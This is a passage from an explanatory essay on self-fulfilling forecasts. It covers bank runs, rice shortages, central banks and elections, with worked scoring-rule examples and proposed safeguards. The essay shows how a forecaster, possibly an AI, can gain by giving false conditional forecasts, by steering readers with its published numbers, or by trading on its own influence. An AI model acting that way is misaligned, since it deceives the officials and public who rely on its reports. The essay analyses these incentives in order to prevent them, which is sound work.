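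This works because the outcome is forecast-invariant, meaning that once we know which action people took, the forecast makes no further difference. We can check this by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Every route from the forecast to the outcome must pass through the action, and no hidden factor may influence both the action and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only the diagram, and there is no such hidden factor, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when every route passes through the action.

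A forecast can affect whether a bank fails without first influencing the government's decision. If a newspaper published a bank's chance of failing with and without a government guarantee, depositors could read it too. A forecast of 60% without a guarantee might start a run before the government had decided whether to offer one.

The newspaper could add the depositors' behaviour to the condition. For the small bank with 100 depositors described earlier, it could announce that the bank can repay everybody in full as long as no more than 50 withdraw early. That remains true however many people read it, because publication does not change what the bank's loans are worth. But a depositor deciding whether to withdraw mainly wants to know whether more than 50 people will do so, and the newspaper no longer forecasts that. Conditional forecasts often remove the feedback in this way, by making the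 outcome that is hardest to predict a condition of the forecast.

That tradeoff can still be worthwhile. A government deciding whether to guarantee deposits needs to know what a guarantee would achieve and doesn't need a forecast of its own decision. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) similarly argues that AI should help policymakers explore several possible futures instead of focusing on one. She warns that AI forecasts could otherwise become self-fulfilling by influencing officials, markets or the public.

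Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention that Covid-19 forecasters in Germany and Poland took the simpler approach of forecasting only a short way ahead, before any new restrictions could have much effect. This suits an epidemic, but a bank run can be over in a day, so even a short-range forecast could change its course.

### Forecasts about actions nobody took

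The main objection to conditional forecasts is that events test only one of them. If officials impose distancing, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. That is why the forecaster in the earlier example of two rescue plans could gain by understating plan A's chances. The central bank then chose plan B, so the false forecast for plan A was never tested.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot guarantee honest forecasts, even about the action people do take. If an honest forecast would lead officials to choose an action with unpredictable results, and a slightly false one would lead them to choose an action with predictable results, the forecaster can get a better score by giving the false one.

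One reply is that the decision-maker can sometimes choose at random. In the rescue example, where plan A had a 50% chance of success and plan B a 25% chance, suppose that the central bank adopts the plan with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. It then divides the forecaster's Brier score by the probability of the choice it made, so a score for the unlikely plan counts twenty times over. On average each plan now contributes equally, however rarely the central bank picks it:

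| What the forecaster says | Expected Brier score, no randomising | Expected weighted score, with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 25% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| A 20%, B 25% (false) | 0.19 | 0.53 |

Lower scores are better, so the lie pays without randomising and costs the forecaster 0.09 with it.

The central bank's average loss from randomising looks small, since its chance of success falls from 50% to 48.75%. But about once in twenty crises, officials would have to explain why they had drawn lots and knowingly chosen the worse plan. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when the bad option is bad enough. Choosing the bad option very rarely does not solve the problem, because the forecaster then needs an enormous number of cases to learn from. Randomising is much more realistic for small, repeated decisions, such as which shops should limit purchases of rice.

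A second approach is to pay the forecaster mainly for results. Suppose the central bank pays 1 if the rescue works, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster expects to earn 0.65. Exaggerating plan A's chances to 70% lowers this to 0.64, and tricking the central bank into plan B lowers it to 0.41. Boeken and colleagues prove that this approach works if the largest possible bonus is smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. Here the largest bonus is 0.2 and the gap is 0.25.

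The central bank would have to know roughly how big that gap is and be able to quantify success. Hudson points out that this is often difficult. The scheme can also fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or reports. Another drawback is that it gives an AI system a direct stake in events, while part of the appeal of a pure forecaster was that it had none.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to score only the forecaster's error and ignore how unpredictable the outcome was. For n cases with the same forecast f and the same action, where the event happened in a share s of them, the score is

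(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck in a small group. In the earlier loan example, a false forecast of 0% had a better Brier score than the correct forecast of 40%. This formula gives the correct forecast the better expected score, 0 versus 0.04 for the false one. But the method needs at least two outcomes for every action people take. A lender has that many, but a forecaster of export bans usually doesn't.

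None of this helps unless the forecaster is good at conditional questions, and AI systems have done worse on those than on ordinary ones.

### Other precautions and what they cost

A forecaster can estimate how readers will react before publishing a forecast, for example by showing it to a small group. A good estimate would let it publish a number that stays correct after readers react. But a small test misses how people react to each other, which made the difference between a mild and an explosive response in the hoarding example. The forecaster could also use the estimate to steer readers, so a company would be wise to keep these estimates in a separate system that isn't rewarded for the published forecast's accuracy.

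Stating the assumed reaction is easier. In the first rice example, the forecaster could announce that the chance of a shortage is 10% if households shop as usual and 20% once they have reacted to this announcement. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, discusses such two-step warnings. A teacher might tell a student that she will probably fail the test as things stand, but is far more likely to pass if she studies for 50 hours. Such a warning cannot defeat itself. Levmore adds that it is also hard to disprove, which makes it harder to hold the forecaster to account. Conditions also get dropped when people repeat a forecast, as when Johnny Carson's writers left out the word "potential" from a congressman's warning about toilet paper.

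A shortage warning can include how much food is in stock, when the next supplies will arrive and how much each household should buy. Someone who knows that two ships of rice will dock next week has little reason to buy enough for three months. But these details reassure people only when stocks are good, and once readers expect stock figures with every warning, they will take a missing figure as bad news. Even good news may prompt people to buy more, as tweets correcting a toilet-paper rumour may have done in Japan.

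Briefing the authorities first gives them time to act. A deposit insurer warned on Friday that a bank run is likely can have a guarantee ready by Monday to stop it. But everyone who attends the briefing could trade on it, and a government might press the forecaster to withhold bad news. Whether to brief officials depends on what they would do with the forecast. I would be happier briefing the deposit insurer than a trade ministry that may respond to private news of a rice shortage by banning exports before importers can prepare.

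Private briefings also make it easy to fake a track record. Levmore notes that a forecaster could give different predictions to separate audiences and later point to the ones that came true. Keeping a sealed, dated copy of every forecast would prevent this and take little effort.

If an agent publishes on fixed dates, nobody gets a head start and nobody can take the timing as a sign of alarm. But everyone then reacts at the same moment, knowing that everyone else has just seen the same number. Cornand and Heinemann recommend irregular timing for imprecise information for this reason. A monthly schedule is also useless when a bank can fail in a day, and awkward for an AI assistant that answers questions at any hour. A schedule seems clearly worth having for harvest forecasts, since little changes from one week to the next.

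### Forecasters who trade

Suppose a forecasting company shorts $10 million of a bank's shares, then publishes a high probability of a run on the bank. If the shares drop 10%, the company makes about $1 million, whether or not the bank fails. The company then profits from its influence, and it needs to be accurate only so that people keep listening to its forecasts.

The best argument for letting forecasters trade is that people who risk their own money are more believable. Levmore gives the example of the investor Warren Buffett. If he buys shares at $30, his purchase and those of people who copy him might push the price to $33. Buying at $33 can still be sensible, because he chose that company over many others and probably expected it to rise by more than 10%. But if he was wrong, the price falls back when the company's earnings disappoint.

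Levmore also argues that an influential investor can make his own forecast look wrong. If Buffett says that private equity (funds that buy companies not traded on the stock market) is a bad investment, money leaves the industry. The remaining funds then have only enough money for their best ideas, so their returns rise and Buffett looks mistaken. Levmore calls this argument theoretical, and the data on private equity are too poor to test it.

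Instead of banning trades, a regulator could make a forecaster hold its position until the outcome is known. This works well for a harvest forecast, since a forecaster that bet on a poor harvest then profits only if the harvest is poor. It does harm when the forecast is of a bank run, because a forecaster that profits only if the bank fails has a strong reason to help it fail. A ban is therefore safer for any event that the forecast can cause. The ban would have to cover the forecasting company's staff and owners too, and clients would still be free to trade on the forecasts they had bought. The company would also lose trading income, which may be why some of the best forecasts never become public.

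Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, it is market manipulation to take a position in an asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The rule would not stop a forecaster with no position from honestly publishing a forecast that starts a run.

### Changing the reaction instead of the forecast

Regulators can also leave forecasts alone and change what people gain by reacting to them. Levmore suggests in passing that the law might reward investors who do not join a run, which would go further than deposit insurance.

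Much of his essay concerns the opposite danger, that people take too few precautions. He builds on an argument by the economist Alex Tabarrok. A politician who pays for flood defences after a warning gets little credit if they work, because the flood then does no damage and the warning looks like a false alarm. One remedy is to pay for precautions with borrowed money and have the people who later benefit repay it, as tolls repay the cost of a bridge. Levmore would find out who is good at forecasting by testing people on predictions that nobody else sees, much as the counterfactual oracle is scored on hidden answers. He does not recommend any particular law.

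Self-fulfilling AI forecasts pose a particular problem for central banks, which act largely through what people expect them to do. *AI-based forecasting and market expectations* (Beretta, Dianova and colleagues, 2025) offers a conceptual model of how widely available AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling, and discusses eight strategies that central banks might adopt in response. The four researchers, two of whom teach at the German central bank's university, urge central banks to make adapting to AI forecasts a priority, but their model describes a possible mechanism and does not document a case.

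If millions of people ask similar AI systems about interest rates and hear that a cut is likely, markets may lower long-term rates before the central bank acts. The bank then has to cut rates or upset markets. Morris and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2006, that a central bank which shapes market expectations and then looks to markets for guidance will see "merely its own reflection". With AI forecasts, the bank might mistake the AI systems' prediction for the independent judgement of thousands of investors.

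Beretta and colleagues credit the EU with pioneering comprehensive AI law but think such subtler risks are easy to overlook. For example, the EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, but not public forecasts of bank runs or food shortages. The omission is understandable, because a credit score can harm an identifiable person, while nobody can yet show that an AI forecast has caused a run.

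### Who chooses among several correct forecasts

The newspaper's three forecasts of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90%, are all correct, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. If the company doesn't choose deliberately, the result will be an accident of its training method. Fybish and Susnjak warn that repeated retraining may settle on an unfair result.

For a bank run the choice is easy. When several forecasts would each come true if published, a regulator could require forecasters in advance to publish the one with the lowest risk, with no loss of accuracy. The danger is that officials with this power will soon want incorrect forecasts too, and might ask for 3% in a bad week because it sounds calmer. Public authorities should therefore be allowed to choose only among forecasts that would come true. Forecasters can't always tell which ones would, because they usually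 have only a rough estimate of the response function.

Forecasts of shortages are harder to handle because people's interests differ. A forecast that persuades importers to build reserves early may protect them from a later crisis but immediately raise prices for poor families in exporting countries. An AI company has no particular right to make that trade-off, and a government that makes it will favour its own citizens.

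Governments should have no say over election forecasts. Even a neutral-sounding rule, such as publishing the correct forecast closest to what would happen without one, can hurt a candidate. Suppose she has a 45% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, and forecasts of 30% and 70% would each be accurate if published. The rule selects 30%, which lowers her chance by 15 percentage points. Publishing no probability seems fairest because it would leave her chance at 45%, but it works only if no other influential forecaster publishes one.
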